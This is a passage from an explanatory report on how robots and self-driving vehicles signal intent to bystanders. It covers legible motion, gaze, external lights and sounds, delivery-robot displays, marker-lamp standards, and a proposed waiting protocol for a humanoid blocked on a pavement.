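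Newer methods learn legible movement from examples, so nobody has to write a formula for every situation. Many use diffusion models, which start with random noise and refine it step by step into a path. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes one with a setting that runs from −1 (ambiguous) through 0 (predictable) to 1 (legible). At its most legible setting, it matched the computed scores of an earlier system, Legibility Diffuser, and still completed every task. *Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises Legibility Diffuser because it doesn't adjust to how ambiguous the surroundings are and its settings must be tuned by hand. A robot approaching a door with people on both sides needs to choose its path more carefully than one on an empty pavement, which has little reason to exaggerate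 its movement.

If a person partly controls a robot, it may have no goal of its own to show. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot should move in a way that reveals its estimate of what the operator wants, and how certain that estimate is. This would help the operator notice a wrong estimate, but a bystander who didn't know there was an operator would have trouble interpreting the movement.

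Computed scores of how clearly a movement shows its goal are a weak substitute for asking people. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano, 2022) compared ten scoring methods from six papers. The researchers filmed a robot arm making eight movements towards one of three objects, and asked 640 people to guess the target after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of each movement. Most methods' scores had a correlation of around 0.5 with how often people guessed correctly. If the scores follow a bell curve, a method with that correlation puts two movements in the right order about two times out of three, compared with half the time by chance.

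Methods based on rewards had negative correlations. Their formulas penalised long movements, but people guess better when they have seen more of a movement. In a second test, 102 people watched a simulated arm from one of three angles. The angle affected how well they guessed, but most methods didn't account for it, and Dragan's formula wrongly rated the straight path as more legible. The researchers didn't adjust the methods to suit these tasks, so careful tuning might improve the results. A high computed score still doesn't guarantee that a passer-by will understand the movement.

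### Where it is going and what it wants

In nearly all of these experiments, people had to say which object, table or side a robot was heading for. A frightened bystander wants to know what the robot will do when it arrives, which even a perfectly legible path would not show. The robot waiter that comes to a table might be bringing soup, and the robot that came up behind a girl in Cologne was part of a sexual prank. Both were heading for a person, and a more legible path would only have made that clear sooner.

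Knowing what a robot will do next doesn't necessarily make people trust it. For *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people videos of the four-legged robot Spot. Expressive body movements raised the share of correct guesses about the robot's next action from about 14% to 44%, but didn't significantly change how much people trusted it to move safely.

Legible motion should help most when people are suspicious about where a robot is going. Someone who thinks a robot is following them expects it to keep going the same way they do, so if it turns off early towards a door, that is good evidence that it isn't following them. If they suspect that it is filming them, they can learn very little from its path.

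Legible motion also can't help when the robot is stationary. In the police account from Macau, the robot was standing still behind the woman because it couldn't get past. The corridor results suggest that a robot in that position should wait towards the side on which it plans to pass, or back away a little, so that it isn't pointing at the person when they turn round. Nobody seems to have tested this with people who didn't know a robot was there.

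In a direct test, researchers would send a robot past people who weren't expecting it, sometimes by a legible path and sometimes by the shortest one, and record who stepped back, hurried away or complained. They could then ask people what they thought the robot was doing, before telling them anything about it. They could also tell some people an unfavourable story about the robot beforehand, to see whether a legible path helps those who are already suspicious.

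Such a test would need far more people than most of these experiments had. Suppose that 10% of passers-by take an ordinary robot's approach as hostile and that legible motion halves this. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. The tea experiment had 18 participants and each corridor experiment had 45, which was enough to show that people understood a robot's movement sooner, but not whether fewer people would feel threatened by it.

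## What do gaze, lights and sounds tell a bystander?

A robot standing still can't use movement to show where it is going, but it can turn its head, switch on a light or make a sound. Such signals help only if people notice and understand them. In Macau, the robot's lights reportedly alarmed the woman who turned round and found it behind her.

### Glances that reveal a target

People often look at a thing before they reach for it, so a glance can reveal a goal before the rest of the body moves. Mutlu, Yamaoka and colleagues (2009), in *Nonverbal Leakage in Robots*, tested whether a robot's glance works the same way. They first filmed two pairs of men playing a guessing game. One player secretly picked one of 14 everyday objects on a table, and the other asked yes-or-no questions to identify it. Just before answering, the player who had picked the object often glanced at it while trying to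 hide the glance.

The researchers then programmed two robots to glance in this way. Geminoid closely resembles a man, while Robovie has a simple, stylised face. Twenty-six students each played eight rounds against one of the robots. In half of the rounds, the robot glanced at its object for 0.4 seconds before two of its first three answers. In the other half, it paused for the same length of time without glancing, so its timing gave no clue.

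Students needed fewer questions and less time to find the object when the robot glanced at it. Those who said they had noticed the glances did no better than the others, so people may use such cues without being aware of them. The time saving was clear with Geminoid but not with Robovie. This is only weak evidence that a humanlike face matters, because with so few students the difference between the robots could easily be due to chance. The glances also seemed to help only the 13 students who owned pets. Living with a pet may help people read a robot's cues, but this result may also be due to chance in a small sample.

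A glance gives only a rough direction. In a follow-up, 12 people tried to say which of the 14 objects a robot or a person was looking at. They were right 40% of the time for Geminoid, 38% for the person and 32% for Robovie, compared with 7% for random guessing. If people's mistakes are spread evenly over the other objects, a glance they read correctly 40% of the time gives about 0.6 times as much information as a yes-or-no question that halves the number of possible objects. If a robot looks at one person in a group, the people on either side could easily think it is looking at them.

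A robot can also look at the place where something is about to happen. Moon, Zheng and colleagues (2014), in *Meet Me where I'm Gazing*, filmed people handing each other bottles of water 120 times. In 68% of the handovers, the giver looked at the spot where the bottle would change hands. In another 13%, the giver looked there first and then up at the receiver's face. The researchers programmed a PR2, a two-armed robot with a movable head, to do the same, and had it hand bottles to visitors at a university event.

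The robot's arm took about two seconds to reach the handover point. When its head stayed pointed at the floor, people reached for the bottle after 2.54 seconds on average. When its head turned to the handover point, they reached after 1.91 seconds, just before the arm got there. When the robot also looked up at their face, the average was 2.26 seconds, which wasn't clearly different from either of the other averages.

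Of the 96 people whose results counted, more preferred the version that looked at their face, but the margins (21 to 11 against looking only at the handover point, and 19 to 13 against looking at the floor) could be due to chance. Twelve people praised the eye contact or head movement in their comments, and another twelve said they noticed no difference between the versions. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers* offers a likely explanation for the latter, that a handover draws attention to the robot's hand and away from its eyes. Someone afraid of a robot may similarly watch the arm that could hit them and miss what its head is doing.

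### What it means to be looked at

In the guessing game, the robot looked at the object it had chosen. But a driver who looks at a pedestrian has probably noticed them and may be about to stop. So a robot that turns its face to a stranger could be coming for them or making sure to avoid them, and the stranger can't tell which from the look alone.

Pedestrians tend to find eye contact from a driver reassuring. In *The effect of drivers' eye contact on pedestrians' perceived safety* (2022), 1,835 people watched videos of an approaching car and held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross. They felt safe more often when the driver made eye contact. Eye contact can also influence the driver. *Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) cites an experiment in which drivers stopped more often for pedestrians who stared at them. Artificial eyes on a car may reassure pedestrians too,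 but staring at them won't make the software more likely to stop.

There is little evidence on whether a long look from a robot feels like monitoring or a threat. The glances in the guessing game lasted less than half a second. The PR2 looked at people's faces only as it finished handing them a bottle, and one person took this as confirmation that the bottle was "good to take". The disc experiments on the wolfpack effect are more relevant, but their results conflict on whether people avoid discs whose "eyes" face them.

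How long a robot looks at someone probably matters. A robot that glances at a passer-by and then looks where it is going behaves much as a polite person would, but one that turns its head to follow somebody down the street behaves more like a guard. Researchers could test this by having a robot in a public square behave each way and measuring how much room people give it. They would need to keep the robot's face the same, because a face can be unsettling whatever it is looking at. Some of the students who played against Geminoid said that its humanlike appearance distracted them and made them nervous, though the nervousness wore off.

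### Eyes on a car

Several teams have put eyes on cars to replace the look a driver might give. In *Eyes on a car*, Chang, Toda and colleagues (2017) tested a virtual car whose eyes looked at a pedestrian to show that it was going to stop. People took an average of 2.03 seconds to decide correctly whether to cross when the car had eyes, compared with 2.32 seconds when it didn't. They also felt safer when the eyes looked at them.

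The team later fitted a golf cart with two large robotic eyes, as described in the University of Tokyo's *Can eyes on self-driving cars reduce accidents?* (2022). A hidden driver steered the cart and a researcher moved the eyes by remote control. Nine women and nine men watched 360-degree recordings in a virtual-reality headset, imagining they were in a hurry. They faced the crossing 40 times and had three seconds each time to decide whether to step out. When the cart had eyes, the eyes pointed at the pedestrian if the cart was going to stop and away if it wasn't.

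The eyes helped men and women in different ways. Without them, the men often chose to cross when the cart wasn't going to stop, and the eyes made this dangerous mistake less common. The women more often waited when they could have crossed, which was harmless but inefficient, and they did this less when the cart had eyes. The eyes made little difference to the men's choices when the cart was going to stop, or to the women's when it wasn't. The researchers hadn't expected the difference between men and women, and they noted that age and background might also have affected people's choices.

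A difference in boldness would be enough to produce this pattern. If a group crosses 80% of the time when it has no information about safety, it will make the dangerous mistake of crossing in 80% of the unsafe trials and the inefficient mistake of waiting in only 20% of the safe ones. Good information can therefore reduce the dangerous mistake far more. The reverse is true for a group that crosses only 20% of the time. With nine people in each group, the experiment can't show that men in general are bolder, but it does suggest that a signal's benefit depends on which mistake a person already tends to make.

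The experiment also gives little reason to prefer eyes to a lamp. The eyes always showed correctly whether the cart had noticed a participant, and participants had no other way to tell. Any accurate signal might have helped as much once people knew what it meant. Some participants found the eyes cute, others creepy or scary. Takeo Igarashi, one of the researchers, said the team had built the simplest eyes it could afford, and that even a professional designer would struggle to please everybody.

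A more serious problem is that artificial eyes may have nothing to do with what the machine detects. In the Tokyo experiment, a person made sure the eyes pointed the right way. On a real vehicle, the cameras and lidar can be anywhere on the body and can cover every direction at once, as the camera on the bins at Astor Place did. A bystander who steps out of the eyes' apparent line of sight may think the machine can no longer see them when it is still recording. It is more dangerous if a bystander in front of the eyes thinks the machine has noticed them when its software has failed to detect them.

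Designers could avoid the second mistake by making the eyes turn to a person only when the software has detected that person and plans to give way. The Tokyo team hopes to connect its eyes to self-driving software. Even then, people could still make the first mistake, because a machine with two eyes on the front will look as if it can't see behind itself.

### Lights, symbols and words

Researchers usually call a signal on the outside of a car an external human-machine interface, or eHMI. It may indicate that the car has detected a pedestrian, that the car will stop, or that the pedestrian should cross. These meanings differ because a car can detect a pedestrian without stopping, and it can stop while a van in the next lane keeps going.

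Recent designs mix messages about what the car has detected with messages about what it will do. *On face value* (Large, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) studied how pedestrians respond to an apparently driverless car with humanlike displays. According to Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Ghost driver reveals what visual cues from autonomous cars may prove most helpful*, a researcher disguised as a car seat drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham's campus for several days. An LED strip showed designs ranging from something like the pupil of an eye to a face with short messages such as "I have seen you" or "I am giving way". Of these two messages, only "I am giving way" bears directly on whether it is safe to cross. "I have seen you" might even worry someone who suspects the car of filming them.

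Manufacturers' ideas have varied just as much. The Japanese electronics industry association JEITA describes two concepts from 2017. In Ford's, a bar of light gathers in the centre, flashes four times and then stays still when the car sets off again. In Daimler's, the car stops at a zebra crossing and shows the words "go ahead" and an arrow on its bumper, while its headlights turn into animated eyes. Anyone who reads English could understand Daimler's display at first sight, but Ford's four flashes mean very little without an explanation. Colours are also ambiguous, because a green light on a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going.

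Bystanders have not had the machine's signals explained to them. Liu, Hirayama and Watanabe (2021), in *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-automated Driving Car Interaction*, warn that people may not fully recognise a car's intention from its external signal, and propose teaching them the reasoning behind the signal. That could work for people who live where the cars operate, but a tourist would still have to guess what the signal means.

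People can also learn what light signals mean from experience. Kaleefathullah, Merat and Lee (2022), in *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, summarise earlier studies in which light signals made no sense to people at first but became clear after a few trials. They add that people without instruction might overlook a strip of lights. In a laboratory, the same car can come round again a minute later, but a pedestrian who meets one such car a month may forget what the light meant, or may meet another company's car with a different code.

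Text avoids much of this learning, but it doesn't help small children, people who can't read the language or anyone too far away to make out the letters. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) found that pedestrians crossed earlier and more confidently when a fully automated car had an external display. They also reported trusting the car more and feeling safer. The features they considered most necessary were text, labels, a speedometer and pedestrian silhouettes. The speedometer shows the car's current speed, which people can roughly check for themselves, rather than what the car will do next. A falling number shows that the car is braking, perhaps before people could see it from the movement alone.

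### Is the car's movement enough?

Some researchers doubt that cars need extra signals. In their survey of the dispute, de Winter and Dodou list several reasons, including that the many competing designs have no common standard. Another is that pedestrians mainly go by how a car moves, so there may be no missing information for signals to supply. On this view, people never depended much on the driver's face, and can cross in front of a driverless car by watching it slow down.

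Rothenbücher and colleagues tested this on Stanford's campus with a car that had no special displays. The driver wore a costume that looked like an empty car seat, and the car had external sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car". Sixty-seven people encountered it at a pedestrian crossing or a roundabout. The driver drove cautiously on the first day. On the second day, he approached faster, stopped later and briefly started forward again just as somebody was about to cross.

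People reported seeing no driver, but Rothenbücher and colleagues found that they still managed the encounter smoothly, except when the car moved into the crossing as they were about to step out. This exception fits the view that movement matters most, since one small movement cancelled the signal the car gave by stopping. The cleaning robots that Brown and colleagues filmed at an airport caused the same trouble when they stopped for travellers and then set off again into their path.

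Another hidden-driver study, *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), had a similar result. All the pedestrians crossed in front of the car without any added signal, which suggests that its motion may be enough in ordinary encounters. However, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), which included a field study of 130 people in the Netherlands, reports that pedestrians changed their behaviour when they met a hidden-driver car. The two findings are compatible, since someone can hesitate and still cross successfully.

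Field studies like these have the advantage that people don't know they are in an experiment, but researchers can safely run them only where cars are slow. At the Stanford crossing, pedestrians also had right of way over cars leaving a car park, so anybody would have expected the car to stop. A signal would add more on a faster road with no marked crossing, where a pedestrian doesn't know whether the car will stop.

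A signal can also come before the movement. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour brakes at a steady 3.5 metres per second squared. After one second it is still travelling at 37 kilometres per hour, and it takes about four seconds and 28 metres to stop. If a light comes on one second before the braking starts, a pedestrian learns what the car will do when it is still at full speed and about 14 metres short of the point where it begins to brake.

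During that second, however, the pedestrian cannot check whether the light is accurate. Waiting to see the car slow down removes most of the benefit of the early signal, so a pedestrian who wants that benefit has to rely on the light completely, which is dangerous if it is wrong.

Pavement robots may need signals more than cars do, even though they are slower. When a car stops at a crossing, people usually assume that it is giving way. A delivery robot's stop is more ambiguous because it could be waiting for you to pass or waiting for help. Watching it for longer doesn't show which, but a display could.

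### When the signal is wrong or meant for someone else

Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested what happens when people trust a signal too much. Sixty people each went through 50 crossings in a simulator, a room where they could walk around a projected street and see their own bodies. When the approaching car was going to stop, a band of lights on it sometimes came on. For half the participants, the lights came on a second before the car began to brake, and for the others a second after. Those who got the early signal crossed sooner.

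Twice during the session, the lights came on but the car didn't stop. Kaleefathullah and colleagues found that 35% of participants walked onto the road the first time this happened. Some went far enough for the virtual car to hit them. They had started walking as soon as the lights came on and realised too late that the car wasn't slowing down. Most of the others seem to have waited for the car to brake.

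The timing of the signal made no clear difference to how many people walked out at the first failure, but it seemed to matter at the second. According to *External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, some people used to the late signal were on the road at the second failure, but nobody used to the early one was. The researchers suspect that the early signal had given people time to learn to wait and check. Trust fell to about 2 on a ten-point scale after each failure and recovered as soon as the signal worked again, although people used to the early signal remained somewhat warier.

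These figures don't show how many people would step in front of a real car. Participants knew that the car couldn't hurt them, and they had seen the lights work correctly 18 times before the first failure. But the researchers excluded seven people from the analysis because they kept walking in front of cars that weren't going to stop, so the people analysed were more careful than the full group of participants.

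Even rare errors could matter if cars like this became common. Suppose a signal comes on wrongly once in 10,000 crossings. In a million crossings it would be wrong 100 times, and if 35% of people responded by crossing, as in the simulator, 35 would walk in front of a moving car. Automatic emergency braking might save many of them. A company that adds a signal to make crossing smoother would still need to show that the time it saves is worth that risk.

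A signal can mislead people even if it works perfectly, because everyone in view can see it. Suppose that a pedestrian thinks there is an even chance that a car will stop for them. Its light comes on in 95% of cases when it is going to stop for them, and in 1% of cases when it isn't. When they see the light, the probability that the car will stop for them is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01) ≈ 99%

Now suppose that the light also comes on when the car is going to stop for somebody further down the road, so that it appears in 20% of the cases when the car won't stop for this pedestrian. The probability falls to

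0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20) ≈ 83%

About one lit car in six will then drive past them, although the light is accurate every time. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest teaching pedestrians that a signal may be meant for someone else. A display showing where the car will stop might also help, if people could read it quickly enough.

On streets with several lanes, a pedestrian can't tell from one car's signal what the car beside it will do. This makes "Go ahead" a particularly risky message, since a pedestrian could think it applies to the whole road, whereas "I am giving way" refers only to one vehicle. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) uses eye tracking to investigate how signals interfere with crossing on such streets. *eHMI for All* (2026) examines how signals affect cyclists and drivers as well as pedestrians. Both experiments took place in virtual reality, where researchers can include traffic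 that would be too dangerous for a field study, but where participants face no consequences for a mistake.

### Sounds from behind

A bystander who is facing away from a robot can't see its lights or eyes. The women in Macau and Philadelphia both had a robot come up behind them, and neither saw it in time to interpret a display. Sound can reach people who are facing away or looking at a phone.

A sound has to reach a bystander early to be useful. *'It's kind of adorable'*, a Caplin News article about delivery robots in South Florida, gives a top speed of 11 miles per hour (about 4.9 metres per second). At that speed, a robot first heard ten metres behind someone walking at 1.4 metres per second reaches them in just under three seconds. That is enough time to step aside, provided they can tell which side the robot will pass on.

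A warning tone that carries ten metres is much louder up close. In the open air, ignoring echoes, sound falls by about 20 decibels between one metre and ten metres from its source. If the tone has to reach a walker ten metres away at 60 decibels, roughly the level of conversation, it will be about 80 decibels one metre from the robot. Most people would judge it about four times as loud there.

Sudden, close sounds startle people most easily. A robot that stays silent until it detects a person a metre ahead and then beeps would probably frighten the person it is trying to help. A quiet hum that grows louder as the robot approaches should be gentler, but everyone along the route has to listen to it, including people at home who don't need a warning. Caplin News reports that Miami Beach residents have raised concerns about noise from delivery robots.

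A hum also reveals only that something is there. If a robot is keeping its distance behind a walker, the hum will stop when they stop and start again when they do, which could make the robot seem more like a pursuer. A recorded voice asking to get past would at least make the robot's goal clear. But an unexpected voice from behind at night might not calm anyone, so designers should test it on people who don't know that a robot is coming. Kaleefathullah and colleagues tested misplaced trust in a simulator without sound, so their results can't help with this.

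### What delivery robots show on the street

Delivery robots already have faces, lights and screens, though these do more to make people like the robot than to explain its next move. Aduke Thelwell, who handles communications for Serve, told Caplin News that the company designed its robot's face, lights and movement with human interaction in mind. Serve also gives each robot a name, such as Farnoosh or Gigi. Thelwell said the aim was to make the robot a "good neighbor on the sidewalk".

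This can be very charming. A retired dentist visiting Miami told one of the robots lined up outside a supermarket that it was cute, and its screen displayed a thank-you message. She was delighted. She had learned that software or a person could hear or see her and reply, but not where the robot was going or whether it was about to move.

A friendly face that is always on can't help a bystander tell a safe situation from a dangerous one, because it looks the same whether the robot is going to stop or has failed to detect them. A light that comes on only when the robot is giving way is far more informative. The face is also weak evidence of good intentions, since anyone planning to misuse a robot can give it a smile.

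Advertising on the outside of a robot can make its signals harder to notice. A restaurant in Miami uses a delivery robot partly for marketing, and at Halloween it decorated the robot as a golden fish and invited people to look for it and share photos. A passer-by will probably guess correctly that the robot is meant to attract attention, but may have more trouble finding the small light that shows which way it is about to turn.

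Serve's robots already alert a remote supervisor when they can't work out what to do. Passers-by sometimes step in to help a robot that seems stuck, but they have to guess whether it needs them. If the robot's screen also showed the alert as "Waiting for help", they would know why it had stopped and could walk round it without wondering whether it was about to follow them. Thieves could read the message too, which is a drawback for the company.

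## What should a deployed machine tell bystanders about its purpose and owner?

A screen reading "Waiting for help" would explain why a robot has stopped. Someone who finds a robot in their way may also want to know who runs it, what it records, and how to make it stop or go away. At Astor Place, a man asked passers-by who was responsible for the roving rubbish bins, and pulled one over without finding out.

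### What people ask about delivery robots

In *Understanding the Interaction between Delivery Robots and Other Road and Sidewalk Users*, Yu, Hoggenmüller and colleagues (2024) analysed 117 TikTok videos of delivery robots and 2,067 comments on them. They found the videos in November 2022 by searching for delivery robots together with the words "lost" or "why", and discarded advertisements, staged scenes and heavily edited clips.

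In 89 of the videos, the researchers judged that a lack of communication could have confused people or made the encounter worse. One person filmed a robot that had stopped with nothing visible in front of it and said, "It sees me, so it stopped". The researchers call this a false assumption, though a video can't show what the robot's sensors had detected. Another person saw a robot turning back and forth and offered to get out of its way. At a road crossing, three out of five drivers stopped for a robot that showed no sign of being about to cross. One person shouted "stop!" in fear as a robot came towards them.

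Passers-by helped in 13 of the 14 cases where a robot got stuck, although one group first discussed whether they should. Yu and colleagues suggest that a robot could ask for help through movement, such as by rocking back and forth in front of an obstacle. But one person who saw a robot do much the same thing thought they were the obstacle and offered to get out of the way. A few words on a screen would probably be clearer.

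In the comments, people most often asked or guessed why a robot had behaved as it did (98 comments). Only six comments were about what the robot would do next. Sixty-two were about whether a person or software was in control, and in 41 of those the commenter assumed it was a person. Seventeen were about what the robot could perceive, including whether it was "watching".

These shares are small (98 comments are less than 5% of 2,067), and the search words favoured videos of robots doing something puzzling. People watching a clip at home also have little reason to ask how to make the robot leave. None of the researchers' categories covers who owns a robot or what happens to its recordings. The comments are therefore a better guide to what makes people curious than to what a startled pedestrian needs to know.

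A pedestrian who wants a robot to go away may not know whether it can understand them. In *More than just a Tool*, Chi, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) had 12 employees of a Honda research institute walk around a virtual city with delivery robots in it. Eleven said they found it hard to communicate with the robots. The group was tiny and hardly typical of the public, but people who don't work at a research institute are unlikely to find it easier.

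### A robot that showed it was unsure

Xinyan Yu, who led the TikTok study, also led the field study in *Peek into the 'White-Box'*. The team built a white robot about the size of a delivery robot and drove it by remote control around a university campus. It would stop at a puddle with leaves in it, as if its software couldn't tell whether to go on, and a pair of lenses would flip open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a request for help and a picture with the puddle highlighted. They could answer out loud, and a researcher would then drive the robot on.

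Passers-by helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours. The team's foot-traffic estimates imply that about 13,000 people walked past in that time, or roughly one helpful encounter for every 450 people.

The researchers added a waving flag and later a two-note beep to attract more attention, but many people didn't understand these signals. The team interviewed 21 people who had noticed the robot and left. Nine hadn't realised it needed help. Two took the flag for a greeting, and three took the beep as a warning not to bump into the robot. Five others left it alone because it was somebody else's property. Some passers-by looked around for whoever was in charge, and the robot gave them no way to find out who that was.

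Of the 24 helpers the team interviewed, ten said they trusted the robot more afterwards, and only one said they trusted it less. That is encouraging for companies that worry about admitting a machine's limits. But the study can't show that the display caused the extra trust, because the interviewees were the few people who had chosen to get involved and no comparison robot hid its uncertainty.

### Benches that gave no explanation

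*Animated Public Furniture as an Interaction Mediator* (Yu, Balci and colleagues, 2026) describes how people interpreted machines that came with no explanation. The researchers put three benches in the arcade of a university library. Two of them could move, and a researcher behind reflective glass triggered their movements when visitors appeared. One bench rolled slowly away from the library door to join the other two in front of a sculpture, and the outer two then turned slightly inward. The aim was to get people to sit down and look at the sculpture.

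The team ran this sequence 98 times over five days. Nobody noticed it in 14 of those runs, and people sat down in 33. In 55 interviews, mostly with groups, eleven people connected the benches with the sculpture, twelve thought the benches were an artwork, and five thought they might deliver books. One interviewee thought the benches were lining up to form a "barrier" to stop people from going further.

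Four people said a bench was coming towards them and two said it was following them, depending on which direction they were walking. The bench always took the same recorded path, so it wasn't following anyone. But eleven people thought its movement had something to do with them, and they were partly right, because the researcher waited for visitors before starting it.

The "barrier" misreading is weak evidence that people saw the benches as hostile, because it came from a single interview and the researchers don't report that the person was upset. The benches were also slow, and the visitors were mostly tourists in groups who expected to see art there. The same benches might cause more alarm in an empty street at night.

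People who couldn't explain the benches often looked around for clues. In seven cases they went to the sculpture's information plaque, and some assumed it was there to explain the benches. A short notice in the same place would have reached them. A delivery robot moves, so it has to carry its notice.

### Whom to call

Avride's delivery robots carry a QR code and a phone number for contacting the company, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. These identify the owner, but they are less useful to someone a robot has just hit from behind. As a rule of thumb, a phone can scan a QR code from about ten times the code's width, so a five-centimetre code works only within about half a metre. A number in large print, like those on taxis, would be readable from across the street and in a video.

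Companies must report incidents to PennDOT, Pennsylvania's transport department, within 24 hours. PennDOT can suspend companies that break the reporting rules and revoke the authorisation of those whose robots can't operate safely. Members of the public can also report problems to PennDOT by email, but Li Gordon-Washington made about ten calls after a robot bumped into her, which suggests that few people know this. Printing the department's contact details on every robot would cost almost nothing and would mean that the company didn't hold the only record of a complaint.

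With two separate sources of reports, the department could estimate how many incidents it never hears about. Suppose that companies report 40 incidents in a year, the public reports 30, and 20 of these are the same incidents. The companies have then reported two-thirds of the incidents that the public knew about. If they also reported two-thirds of all incidents, the total is

40 × 30 / 20 = 60

and ten incidents reached nobody. The real total would probably be higher, because serious incidents are more likely to appear in both sets of reports, which makes the overlap misleadingly large.

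### Turquoise lamps

SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), the latest version of industry guideline J3134, recommends turquoise lamps as a common signal that software is driving a car. Mercedes-Benz, which uses them, argues that people are less likely to confuse turquoise with the colours of existing vehicle lights.

J3134 is a recommended practice, so carmakers don't have to follow it unless a law requires them to. California's law allows self-driving cars to carry the lamps but does not require it, and any such lamps must meet SAE's standards, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's bill analysis, *SB 480* (2025). The bill became law in October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB480*, 2025), with a starting date of 1 January 2026, according to CalMatters.

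A United Nations task force is working on an international rule. According to TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025), experts from France and Japan at an October 2025 session supported lamps visible from every side, so that pedestrians as well as police can see them. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a June draft from a group of vehicle-lighting experts, would have made the lamps compulsory. By September, a new GTB draft set requirements only for vehicles that have the lamps, and tentatively allowed countries to ban them. According to GTB's *Autonomous Vehicle Signalling Requirements* (2026), the lamps were still on the agenda for the task force's 26 November meeting.

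The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, warns that the colour could lose its meaning before the public learns it. In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith found turquoise lights on several cars that could only assist a driver. Even a few such cars could make the signal unreliable. Suppose one car in 100 is driving itself with its lamp on, and 2% of the others show turquoise for decoration. Out of 10,000 cars, 100 are using the lamp correctly and 198 aren't, so a pedestrian who sees turquoise has only a 34% chance of looking at a car that is driving itself.

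Even a reliable lamp would show only that software is driving, not whether the car has detected anybody. A similar lamp on a pavement robot could show who is in control, which was the question in those 62 TikTok comments. But it would be harder to design one for a machine like the humanoid in Macau, which was partly programmed and partly remote-controlled.

### Standards for robots that can fall over

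ISO 25785-1, an unfinished standard for robots that have to balance actively to stay upright, may sound the most relevant to humanoids. Press reports describe its status inconsistently, perhaps because catalogues update at different speeds. In mid-2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft, which members of the responsible committee were reviewing. The Serbian standards institute's website still carried ISO's earlier entry for a working draft, dated June 2025. According to *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, an article by Novanta, a company in the working group, the work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so it should finish around mid-2028.

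Even then, the standard wouldn't apply to a humanoid in a residential street, because it covers workplaces that keep the public out or restrict their access. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. A separate ISO series, 4448, is more relevant to bystanders because it deals with mobile robots in public areas.

There were also few laws on humanoids in public when Carl Strathearn and Emilia Sobolewska reviewed them in early 2025. They wrote, in an article republished by ScienceAlert, that only Shanghai had issued guidelines for humanoids and that nothing in the UK stopped anyone from taking one to the pub. They wanted robots to signal their intentions, for example by making a noise when they enter a room. Rules may have changed since then, but a year later lawmakers in Macau were still asking for something as basic as compulsory registration.

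### What the information costs

Every label, light and message takes up some attention, even from people who don't need the information. Someone who passes 20 robots on the way to work doesn't want to read 20 privacy notices. In the TikTok study, Yu and colleagues suggest giving extra details only when people ask for them or seem to want them. A sensible design would always show the owner's name and the robot's number, and provide the rest on request.

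Some people will miss the information however a company provides it. A blind person can't read a screen and would struggle to find a QR code, and a deaf person can't hear a recorded voice. Offering both text and speech helps many of them, but a deaf person facing away from the robot gets neither, so the robot's behaviour has to be acceptable to somebody who receives no message.

A friendly design can also distract people from what a machine records. Of the TikTok comments, 96 called the robots cute or something similar, while only 17 were about what the robots could perceive. One person who helped the robot at the puddle compared it to being with a puppy. Their words were going to a researcher through a microphone and a Zoom call, and the team recorded them. An ethics committee had approved this, and the team gave interviewees a printed information sheet. A company could build an equally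 charming machine and disclose the recording only in a privacy policy that few people read.

The hardest problem is that people usually can't check what a machine tells them, so a sign proves little. The robot at the puddle had a sign saying it was on a delivery, which was a harmless deception. One person helped because they were worried that somebody's order would be late. Four helped because they thought the robot would learn from their help, although a researcher was driving it.

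Some claims are easier to check than others. People can confirm who owns the robot by looking up its number in a public register. A shutter over a camera lens is better evidence than the words "Not recording". If a message announces the robot's next move, people can see within seconds whether it was true.

### A proposal for a robot that can't get past

Nobody has tested this proposal, and its distances and times are only starting points. Suppose a small humanoid robot is walking along a pavement 1.5 metres wide, and a person ahead is standing in the middle, facing away from it and looking at a phone. If the person takes up half a metre, there is half a metre on each side, which is too narrow for the robot to pass safely. The aim is to improve on the behaviour of the robot in Macau, which reportedly waited behind the woman.

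The robot should stop four metres from a person. If the person halts suddenly and the robot is already closer than that, it should back away to four metres at once, provided the space behind it is clear. It should never go faster than half a metre per second near people. Someone who turns round at four metres has at least eight seconds before the robot could reach them, compared with one second if it were a metre away and could move at a metre per second.

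While it waits, the robot should stand on the side where it will pass and face across the pavement, with its arms down. The evidence that people dislike being faced is mixed, but turning away has little downside. The robot should make no gestures, since nobody could tell what the raised arms in Macau meant.

A robot waiting behind someone should stay silent for the first ten seconds, because the person may walk on. It should then play one message at normal speaking volume, in the local language, and show the same words on its chest: "Robot waiting behind you. It will pass on your left when there is room." The message doesn't ask the person to move, because some people can't. If the person asks whose robot it is, a second message should name the owner, state whether the cameras are recording and explain how to complain.

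The operator should be present, wearing a vest with the owner's name on it. They should step in after 20 seconds, or immediately if the robot can't back away, if it stumbles, or if the person shouts, freezes or comes towards it. The operator should take manual control, walk to where the person can see them, and speak to them. If the way is still blocked after 40 seconds, the robot should turn round and take another route.

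Having an operator say "excuse me" at the start might work better than all of this, and a deployer with someone on site should probably try that first. The rules also make the robot slow. At half a metre per second it takes 200 seconds to cover 100 metres, and one 40-second wait adds a fifth to that. A street where it meets people standing still every few metres is unsuitable for it.

### How to test it

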